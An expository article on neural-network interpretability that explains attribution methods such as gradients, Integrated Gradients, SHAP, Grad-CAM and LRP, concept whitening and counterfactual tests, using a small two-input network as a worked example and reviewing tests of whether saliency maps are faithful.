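# What attribution maps, neuron whitening and counterfactual tests reveal about neural networks

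## What is hidden inside a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple calculations. Such networks label photographs, score loan applications and write text. Engineers choose the general form of the calculation, and a training procedure then finds the particular numbers that make it work. The network's answers are often good, but nobody has written down the rules it uses to reach them.

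Attribution maps, concept whitening and counterfactual tests are three types of technique for investigating those reasons. An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Concept whitening retrains a layer of the network so that chosen units align with concepts people can name, such as "bed" or "airplane". A counterfactual test changes the input or something inside the network and records the effect on the output.

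### Nodes, layers and training

The basic unit of a network is the node, which many authors call a neuron. A node receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. The number that comes out for a particular input is the node's activation. With the most common choice of fixed function, a node with inputs x1 to xn computes

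activation = ReLU(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the function max(0, z). It leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so ReLU(0.7) is 0.7 and ReLU(−3) is 0. Without this bend at zero, or some other bend in the function, any stack of nodes would reduce to a single weighted sum.

Nodes are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The input and output layers are easy to understand. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains that in an image classifier, the input layer holds the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and the output layer holds class labels with their probabilities. The layers between them are called hidden layers. Image networks apply the same node at every position in the picture, and the resulting grid of activations is called a channel.

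The weights and biases are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. Training usually starts with random parameters. It runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that error. It then adjusts every parameter a little to reduce the error and repeats this, often millions of times. No step in this process checks whether a node's activation matches anything a person could name.

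Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, writes that developers choose a network's architecture, learning algorithm and training data, but do not typically decide the final values of its parameters. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms either.

If a hidden layer has 512 nodes, its activations for a given input are a list of 512 numbers. This list is also a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space, with one axis per node. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) write a classifier as f(x) = g(Φ(x)), where the feature extractor Φ maps the input x to a latent point z and the classifier g maps z to the answer. Two pictures with the same latent point must therefore get the same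 answer, however different they look.

### A network small enough to read

Here is a complete network with two inputs, one hidden node h and one output:

h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

f(x1, x2) = 1 − h

It has five parameters: the hidden node has weights −1 and −1 and a bias of 1, and the output has a weight of −1 and a bias of 1.

| x1 | x2 | 1 − x1 − x2 | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
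| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

By symmetry, (0, 1) also gives 1, so on inputs of 0 and 1 the network computes "x1 or x2". For inputs between 0 and 1, f equals x1 + x2 until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 for larger sums.

The example comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show a problem with existing attribution methods. In the last row, where the inputs are (1, 1), setting either input to 0 doesn't change the output.

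### Every number printed, and still opaque

Anyone with a trained network's file can print all of its parameters, and can run the network to print all of its activations. In that sense nothing is hidden. The printout is enough to explain the two-input network, because a reader can work out what it does from five numbers and a little arithmetic. But a modest-sized language model has eight billion parameters, and its printout explains very little.

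Neural networks are hard to understand partly because of their size and partly because their hidden nodes are identified only by position. Zednik's running example is a bank's system for assessing loan risk. Its inputs have names, such as income and date of birth, and so does its output, so a clerk can learn that a risk value of 0.794 is high. Zednik imagines that the hidden nodes of such a system might combine an applicant's data into something close to the category "foolhardy". That word would not appear in the file, and the category might not correspond to any single parameter. He also notes that there is often no way to tell in advance whether changing one parameter will transform the system's behaviour or make no visible difference. Philosophers have developed accounts of opacity based on this gap between having the numbers and being able to explain anything with them.

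Early researchers tried something close to labeling the nodes one by one, but found that single nodes tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, a property that Sharkey and colleagues call polysemanticity. Conversely, Chen and colleagues point out that a node may respond reliably to airplanes while much of the network's information about airplanes is in other nodes.

The right label may also be one that a person wouldn't think of. Sharkey and colleagues describe image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Researchers discovered that a small network was solving modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, only after it was trained.

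All three families of technique avoid having to read a printout of the parameters by running the network and observing its activations or outputs. Understanding a network from its parameters alone is a different and harder task. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies this task directly by giving a language model the weights of another network as text, with no way to run that network. The paper compares this to reading a program, whereas the usual methods observe a computation.

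### Four questions in one phrase

"Opening the black box" means answering at least four questions, and each has a separate answer even for the two-input network at (1, 1), where the output is 1.

Attribution maps are meant to show which inputs mattered, which is difficult even in this example. Removing x1 or x2 alone changes nothing, but removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. A method that tests one input at a time will therefore give both a score of zero, while a method that compares (1, 1) with (0, 0) needs a rule for dividing the change of 1 between them.

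The meaning an observer assigns to a hidden node depends on which inputs the observer tries. If someone tries only inputs of 0 and 1, h is active only at (0, 0), so "both inputs are off" looks like a perfect label. But h is also active at (0.5, 0.2), where its value is 0.3 and neither input is off. A better label would be "how far the total of the inputs falls short of 1". In concept whitening, the researcher instead picks the concept first, supplies examples of it, and trains the layer so that a chosen node responds to them.

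*What would have changed the output?* If the inputs stay between 0 and 1, changing only one of them cannot change the output. Their total has to drop below 1. For example, moving to (0.5, 0.2) lowers the output to 0.7. This is a counterfactual explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks such explanations as the closest to what a rejected loan applicant can use, and as the most useful to someone who wants to game the model. Counterfactual tests can also change values inside the network. With the inputs still at (1, 1), setting the activation h to 1 by hand lowers the output to 0. Setting an activation this way is called an intervention.

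*What algorithm do the parameters implement?* This network adds the inputs and caps the total at 1 by calculating the shortfall from 1 and subtracting it from 1. A different network could use two hidden nodes to compute ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), without ever calculating a shortfall. The two networks give the same output whenever neither input is negative. Input-output data from that range can't distinguish them, so identifying the algorithm requires examining the network's internals.

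None of the three families of methods is designed to recover a network's whole algorithm. Interventions on nodes come closest, and they are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer networks step by step. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) described this research as still limited to toy models and small parts of larger ones. Researchers have since applied tracing methods to larger models, but they have not yet fully described a large network's algorithm.

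An answer to one question can be valuable without answers to the others. Zednik retells the (probably apocryphal) story of a network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy tanks by the weather, because the photographs of one side all had sunny skies and the other side's had clouds. An attribution map that highlighted the clouds would have exposed the problem at once, even to someone who knew nothing about the algorithm, but an engineer could not have used it to find which nodes to repair.

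The questions also became prominent at different times. In Sharkey and colleagues' account, much early work used models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. When larger networks arrived, the pressing question became why a network had made a particular decision, and most of the well-known attribution methods date from that period. Interest in how a network solves a whole class of problems grew later, as models began to generalise more widely.

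### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two, because an explanation can easily have one property without the other. For the earlier two-input network at (1, 1), the explanation "The output is 1 because x1 is on, and x2 played no part" is short, clear and easy to accept, but it is unfaithful because x1 and x2 have identical weights.

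In Jacovi and Goldberg's higher-stakes example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, worse than one that looks like nonsense, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right only measures its plausibility, and measuring whether it helps them doesn't show whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

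It is easy to check whether an explanation of a five-parameter network is faithful, because a person can do the arithmetic and compare. Researchers have no known account of a large network's computation to compare an explanation with, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

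Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong somewhere, and a critic can always find where. For example, "the output is the sum of the inputs" is exactly right for the small network at (0.2, 0.3), but at (1, 1) it gives 2 when the network outputs 1. It makes more sense to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and over which inputs.

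### Explaining afterwards or building to be read

A post hoc explanation is an explanation of a finished network that was not built to be explained. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on the vocabulary of the field, defines post hoc interpretability as the ability to get information about a trained model with an additional analytic method, and adds that this does not guarantee fidelity or causal validity. Attribution maps and counterfactual tests are normally post hoc.

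The alternative is an inherently interpretable model. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, defines this as a model whose designers make its internal logic transparent and directly accessible to people. A short decision tree is a standard example. Rudin favors such models, arguing that their explanations are more faithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to pass the same tests as any other. The history of attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a language network draws on each word, supports their point. Researchers once took these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

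Concept whitening falls between the two. Rudin is one of its inventors, and Chen and colleagues class it with the inherently interpretable models, though they acknowledge that it gives only a partial understanding of a network's computations. "Neuron whitening" is a loose name for the same method. "Concept whitening" is more accurate because the procedure transforms a whole layer at once, and its use of concepts distinguishes it from ordinary whitening, an old statistical step that removes correlations from data.

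*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of building for readability to language models. It describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs, which has a layer of labelled concepts just before the output, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. Each output score splits exactly into contributions from that layer. The developers report that the concept module takes up 4% of the parameters, and that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had 2 to 16 times the training compute. The exact split improves on post hoc scoring because it follows from the model's own arithmetic. A separate test is needed to establish whether the direction that carries a concept's label responds to that concept and nothing else.

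## How attribution maps are computed

An attribution method takes a network, an input and usually a baseline, and returns one score for each input feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) writes the scores as a list (a1, …, an), where ai is the contribution of feature xi to the output F(x) relative to the baseline x′. In an image classifier, the features are pixels and F is the output for one class, so the same photograph has one map for "dog" and another for "cat".

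The baseline is an input that represents the absence of whatever the original input contains, such as a black image in place of a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using one by analogy with blame, since people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Some methods don't use a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines attribution broadly, as any mapping from an input and a model to a list of scores. That definition would include a rule that gives every feature the same score for every input, so how informative the scores are depends on the rule.

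### Gradients at the input

The simplest rule scores a feature by its gradient:

score of xi = ∂f/∂xi

A gradient map scores each input feature xi by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when xi changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Training software already computes gradients, so a whole map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, just as people multiply a coefficient by a value in a linear model to get that feature's share of the total.

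For the two-input network at (0.2, 0.3), both gradients are 1, and gradient × input gives 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to the output of 0.5. At (1, 1) the number inside the ReLU is −1, so a slight change to either input leaves h at 0 and the output at 1, and both gradients are 0. Researchers call this saturation, and it can happen in smooth functions too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at x = 1.

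SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, to reduce the noise in gradient maps. On the two-input network at (1, 1), if the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the inputs sum to less than 1 in about 8% of copies, so each input scores about 0.08. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this almost never happens and the scores are 0 again. The scores therefore depend on the noise level, which the user has to choose without a correct value to go by.

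### Occlusion

Occlusion makes a larger change. It replaces part of the input with a reference value, such as grey, and records how far the output drops:

score of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p replaced)

The user slides a square patch across an image and runs the network once for each position. The method needs no access to the network's internals.

In the two-input network at (1, 1), removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so each input scores 0, while a patch that covers both scores 1. Features that can substitute for each other therefore disappear from an occlusion map unless the patch covers all of them at once.

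### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on image networks, whose later layers still have a spatial layout: a position in a channel's grid corresponds to a region of the picture. The method first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in a late layer. It averages these gradients over each channel's grid to get one weight per channel, then adds up the grids using those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

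αk = (1/Z) · Σ(i,j) ∂fc/∂Ak(i,j)

map(i,j) = ReLU( Σk αk · Ak(i,j) )

Here fc is the score of class c, Ak is the grid of channel k, and Z is the number of positions. Suppose one channel has activations 4 and 0 at two positions and a weight of 0.5, while another has activations 1 and 3 and a weight of −0.5. The totals are 1.5 and −1.5. Negative totals become 0, so the map shows 1.5 at the first position and 0 at the second. The program then stretches this coarse map to the size of the picture.

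Averaging the gradients can hide a channel's contribution. If the gradient for a channel is +2 at one position and −2 at another, the channel's weight is 0 and it disappears from the map, even if it was active only where it raised the class score. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying gradients and activations position by position. Grad-CAM's scores also don't add up to the class score, so a bright region has no fixed numerical meaning.

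### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Each node j divides its relevance Rj among the nodes that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

Ri = Σj ( zij / Σi′ zi′j ) · Rj, where zij = (activation of i) × (weight from i to j)

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. The denominator can be close to zero, so a common version called the ε-rule adds a small constant to it. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers.

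In the two-input network at (1, 1), h is 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. The basic rule divides 0 by 0. The ε-rule gives h a relevance of 0, so both inputs score 0 and the output's relevance stays at the bias. LRP gives different scores for the alternative network described earlier, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Its hidden nodes have activations 2 and 1 and feed the output with weights 1 and −1, so they get relevances of 2 and −1. Each node splits its relevance equally between the inputs, so each input gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 (ignoring ε).

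Sundararajan and colleagues consider this kind of dependence a defect. They require *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks with the same output for every possible input should get the same scores, and they construct a pair of such networks on which LRP fails. The requirement makes sense for studying the function that a network computes, but less obviously for studying how a particular network computes it. In this example, though, LRP's scores depend heavily on how its rule handles biases, so they are little help with either question.

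DeepLIFT, from the same 2017 paper as the two-input example, also works backwards but passes on differences from a baseline. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the number inside the ReLU falls by 2 and h falls by 1, so DeepLIFT's basic rule multiplies by 1/2 at that node and gives each input 0.5. It avoids saturation in a single backward pass, but it also fails implementation invariance.

### Integrated Gradients

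Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by measuring the gradient at every point on the way from the baseline to the input:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient with respect to feature i along that line, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from the baseline to the input.

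For the two-input network, the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). Both gradients are 1 in the first half of the line, where the total 2α is below 1, and 0 in the second half. Each gradient therefore averages 0.5, and multiplying it by the feature's change of 1 gives each feature a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the change in output between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

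With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), the same method gives both inputs an attribution of 0. The inputs already sum to 1 there, so the output stays at 1 along the whole line and every gradient past the starting point is 0.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. With five points, the gradient is 1 at α = 0.2 and 0.4 and 0 at the other three, so each input scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 101 points, the total is 0.99. Users can therefore check whether they have enough points by comparing the total with the known change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of that change, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

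They also used the method to find faults in networks. In a network that classified questions by answer type, the name "charles" got a high score as evidence for a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

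### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a network, one first has to define v(S), the output when only the features in a set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is then its average effect when features join one at a time, in every possible order:

φi = average over all orders of [ v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) ]

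Two inputs can be changed in two orders. Starting from the baseline (0, 0), if x1 goes to 1 first, the output rises from 0 to 1, and changing x2 then adds nothing. If x2 goes first, x2 gets an attribution of 1 and x1 gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5. Starting from the baseline (0.5, 0.5), the output is 1 at every step, so both attributions are 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 × 100 image has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! orders, and that even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP is a family of methods that explain models using Shapley values, which they usually approximate. KernelSHAP, its general-purpose version, runs the model on a sample of feature subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. If it used every subset, the regression coefficients would equal the Shapley values. TreeSHAP uses the structure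 of decision trees to compute exact values efficiently for models built from them.

The definition of v(S) can matter more than the approximation. One option replaces absent features with values from a baseline or from other examples. Another averages the model's output over cases that match the present features. Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and the data consists of equal numbers of (0, 0) and (1, 1). At (1, 1), replacing absent features with values from the data gives x1 a score of 0.5 and x2 a score of 0. Averaging over matching cases gives each input 0.25, because knowing x2 reveals x1. The second definition may suit a question about what the features predict, but it gives x2 credit even though the model never uses it. Sarpong and Commey say that the two definitions agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in real data.

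### What the scores should satisfy

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values became popular partly because they satisfy axioms that seem reasonable. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that reliably showed whether a strange result came from a bad attribution method or from the network itself.

*Completeness* requires the scores to sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline x′ to the input x. The scores then account for the whole change, with nothing left out or counted twice. Completeness matters most when people use the sizes of the scores, for example when a model sets an insurance premium and a customer wants to know how much each fact added to the price.

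*Sensitivity* has two requirements. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must have a nonzero score. Second, a feature that never affects the output must score 0. The plain gradient fails the first requirement on the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is similar to the running example but has one input. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Any complete method meets the first requirement, because the one changed feature has to account for the entire change in output.

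*Linearity* means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores should be the same weighted sum of their scores. A bank that averages the outputs of two risk models could then explain the combined output by averaging the two models' scores.

Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. In the two-input example, where the output changes by 1, the scores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (7, −6) are all complete. Only (0.5, 0.5) also satisfies symmetry, which requires that interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores.

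Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they share a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, x1 is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x1. Each feature's Shapley value is 0.5, because whichever feature changes first has no effect and the other then raises the minimum to 1. The researchers say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

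They nonetheless argued that the straight line is the natural choice, since it is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. One set consists of completeness, linearity, a score of 0 for irrelevant features, and a stronger condition that combines symmetry with monotonicity. Anyone who accepts one of these sets is committed to the method within that class, but the theorems don't show that its scores are useful to someone asking a different question.

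Taimeskhanov and Garreau go further and argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that, for a smooth model, any method with completeness, linearity and a score of 0 for irrelevant features must give

scores = gradient at a chosen point × (x − x′) + a remainder

For methods whose scores change only gradually as the model changes, they also bound the remainder by a multiple of the model's greatest curvature, so when a model is nearly linear, all such methods give nearly the same answer as a version of gradient × input. The bound is of little use for the two-input network, whose curvature is all at one kink. Using the gradient at (1, 1) makes the main term 0, so the remainder is the entire answer, (0.5, 0.5).

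### Why correct calculations disagree

At (1, 1), the rules give the two-input network these scores:

| Rule | Question it answers | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | What does a slight change to one input do? | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion with 0 | What happens if one input alone goes to 0? | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | How does the output grow as both inputs rise together from 0? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
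| Shapley values from (0, 0) | What does each input add, averaged over the orders? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0.5, 0.5) | How does the output grow as both inputs rise together from 0.5? | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things, and errors arise when someone mistakes one measurement for another. A score of 0.5 for x1 doesn't mean that removing x1 would lower the output by 0.5, since removing it alone changes nothing, and a score of 0 doesn't mean that x1 is irrelevant to the network.

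Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a path and a definition of absence. This is sound, but users still have to decide which of the questions in the table they are asking. Asking why a network gave a particular output doesn't settle that, and software that produces a map already has the choice built in.

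The choice of baseline is the easiest to overlook. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that produces an output near zero and contains no signal. An image of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change might score zero for "elephant", but it would be a poor baseline because the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. They suggest a black image for photographs, but Sarpong and Commey consider this almost always wrong for images because black pixels can be informative. Each pixel's attribution is multiplied by (xi − x′i), its difference from the baseline, so a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of 0, even in a picture of a black cat.

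Alternative baselines include a blurred copy of the picture and the average training image. Expected Gradients averages the results over many baselines drawn from the training data. For the two-input network, averaging equally over the baselines (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) gives each input 0.25. Averaging removes the need to justify a single baseline, but the attributions then depend on which examples are in the training data.

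### Scores for hidden nodes

The rules so far score inputs, so they would say little about the inside of a network even if everyone agreed on the baseline. The same calculations can score hidden nodes, because the later layers of a network are a function of the activations in any earlier layer. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend Integrated Gradients in this way. They define the *conductance* of a hidden node y as the part of the attribution that passes through it:

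Cond(y) = Σi (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xi) dα

The conductances of all the nodes in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the method is complete for every layer. Without the sum over i, the formula gives the part of a node's conductance that comes from each input, and these values can be drawn as a picture. In an image network, the pictures for one channel highlighted glare in several photographs, and those for another highlighted red areas.

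Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that conductance is equivalent to integrating gradients along the path that the hidden activations follow as the input moves from the baseline. A node's conductance can therefore be computed more simply by multiplying the gradient of the output with respect to the node by the change in the node's activation at each small step, then adding up the products. In the two-input network, as the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in four equal steps, h takes the values 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The gradient of the output with respect to h is always −1, so the products are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and h has a conductance of 1.

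This is a sensible result, because the output rose from 0 to 1 when h switched off. Simpler scores, such as the activation of h or its gradient times its activation, are 0 at (1, 1) and don't capture this effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues add that the activation of a ReLU node is never negative, so it can't show whether the node raised or lowered the output.

In the alternative network, the two hidden nodes have conductances of 2 and −1. Its *input* scores under Integrated Gradients are still 0.5 and 0.5, so hidden-node scores can distinguish two implementations that input scores cannot. But hidden-node scores don't show what a node represents, because a conductance of 1 for h fits either of the labels considered earlier.

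Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 channels. For each of 100 images, they disabled the highest-scoring channels one after another until the predicted label changed, which took 3.7 channels on average and never more than 16. When they instead ranked channels by the average gradient along the path, disabling the top ten changed the label for only 5 of the 100 images. But when they disabled channels individually, the drops in the class score correlated better with gradient × activation (0.92) than with conductance (0.79). They consider that comparison biased, since disabling one channel is close to measuring a gradient. The bias is real, but the result also means that a user who wants to predict the effect of disabling one channel should choose gradient × activation, the simpler score.

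Shrikumar and colleagues compared conductance with DeepLIFT on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of nodes whose activations differed most from the baseline, and checked how well the sum of those nodes' scores predicted the change in output. In the second layer, DeepLIFT's average error was 146 and conductance's was 256. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds to run and conductance took 564. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from baseline did as well as conductance. This was one small network, so it is weak evidence about which rule to prefer elsewhere, but it shows that satisfying stronger axioms doesn't guarantee better predictions.

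### Rules in use for language models

A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers called an embedding. An attribution method scores each number in an embedding, then adds up the scores to get one score per token. The usual baseline for Integrated Gradients is an embedding of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real text. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

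Integrated Gradients and SHAP are still standard choices. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as widely used, often through the software library Captum, and notes that SHAP takes a lot of computation on long texts. Some researchers instead combine the attention weights from all layers, a method called attention rollout. Sarpong and Commey argue that attention weights are at best a partial attribution, since different weights can lead to nearly the same prediction. They regard attribution for large language models as mostly an open problem, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers and partly because it is unclear whether to score tokens, phrases or documents.

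Much of the recent work scores parts inside the model. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) applies six existing methods to the activations of a chosen layer, treating those activations as input features. Two other papers adapt Integrated Gradients to transformers. *LIG* (2026) uses it to analyse flow within layers, and *IG-Lens* (2026) uses it to divide an output probability among layers.

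Researchers also often replace the zero baseline with a second prompt that calls for a different answer. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, write the gradient score of an internal component H as

score of H = ( h(b) − h(s) ) · ∂ℓ/∂H, with the gradient measured on b

Here b is the original prompt, s is the alternative prompt, h is the component's activation, and ℓ is the model's raw score for the original answer minus its score for the alternative. The formula is gradient × input with a meaningful baseline. Their version of Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over prompts between s and b in embedding space. AttnLRP, RelP and GIM start from the same gradient formula and change how the backward pass treats particular parts of a transformer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that scores all components with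 one forward and one backward pass and needs no alternative prompt.

Arora and colleagues' method learns the scores instead of calculating them from a fixed formula. Each training step picks a random number k, mostly preserves the k highest-scoring components, and pushes the others towards their activations on the alternative prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Arora and colleagues prove that the first adjustment is equivalent to a version of gradient × input, and that on average one step gives a version of Integrated Gradients.

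On a public benchmark covering four language models and several tasks, the learned method scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest, and measures how much of the difference ℓ survives. Its scale is hard to interpret, because a selection can score above 1 by leaving out components that lowered ℓ, and Arora and colleagues calculate that a random ranking would score about 0.25. The learned method is also trained directly on ℓ, so we would expect it to have an advantage on this measure. Arora and colleagues report that it also does well on a second measure, which counts how often the model still gives the original answer the higher probability.

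## Whether attribution maps describe the network

An attribution map can be calculated correctly and still not describe the network, so researchers test maps indirectly. They damage the network to see whether the map changes, or remove the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes.

### Randomising the parameters

An explanation of a trained network should change if someone replaces the network's parameters with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by randomising image classifiers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and comparing each new map with the original. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled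 labels. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, summarise the two tests as evidence that saliency methods can be insensitive to a model's parameters or labels.

Attribution maps can look right regardless of what the network has learned, because they tend to follow the edges in the picture, which don't depend on the network's parameters. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in the map may well conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, even if it did not.

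*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that some of these results may be due more to the tasks than to the methods. This could happen with handwritten digits, where most of each image is black. Black pixels have a value of 0, so gradient × input gives them a score of 0 whatever the network's parameters. The digit therefore stands out in the maps of both trained and random networks.

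Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) criticised the order of randomisation in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. When only the last layers are random, the earlier layers still produce the same activations, and the strongest of those will probably still have a large effect on the output. In the two-input network, which is an extreme case, changing the output weight from −1 to 2 changes the gradient × input scores at (0.2, 0.3) from (0.2, 0.3) to (−0.4, −0.6). A map that shows only the relative sizes of the scores stays the same, as it should, because both networks depend on the inputs only through h. Binder and colleagues also found that uninformative, noise-like maps do well on the test. The test can expose a method that ignores the parameters, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

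### Removing pixels and retraining

Another approach is to remove the pixels that a map highlights and see whether the network's output falls. But a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike the pictures the network was trained on, so the output may fall because the picture is strange and not because the missing pixels mattered. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by retraining. The highest-scoring pixels were removed from both the training and test pictures, and a new network was trained on the altered pictures and tested for accuracy. If a map had found the informative pixels, removing them should have hurt accuracy more than removing pixels at random. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several methods did about the same as random removal.

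But retraining produces a different network from the one the map was meant to explain. In the earlier example, the model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and the two are always equal in the data. A faithful map attributes the output entirely to x1. If a tester removes x1 and retrains, the new network can use x2 and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map looks worthless. Retraining measures how much information about the answer remains in the data without the highlighted pixels. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show which pixels the original network used.

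### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests keep the original network. A deletion test starts with the full picture and removes patches from highest score to lowest. An insertion test starts with an empty picture and adds the patches in the same order. The result of each test is the area under the curve of the network's confidence in a class. A good map should have a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

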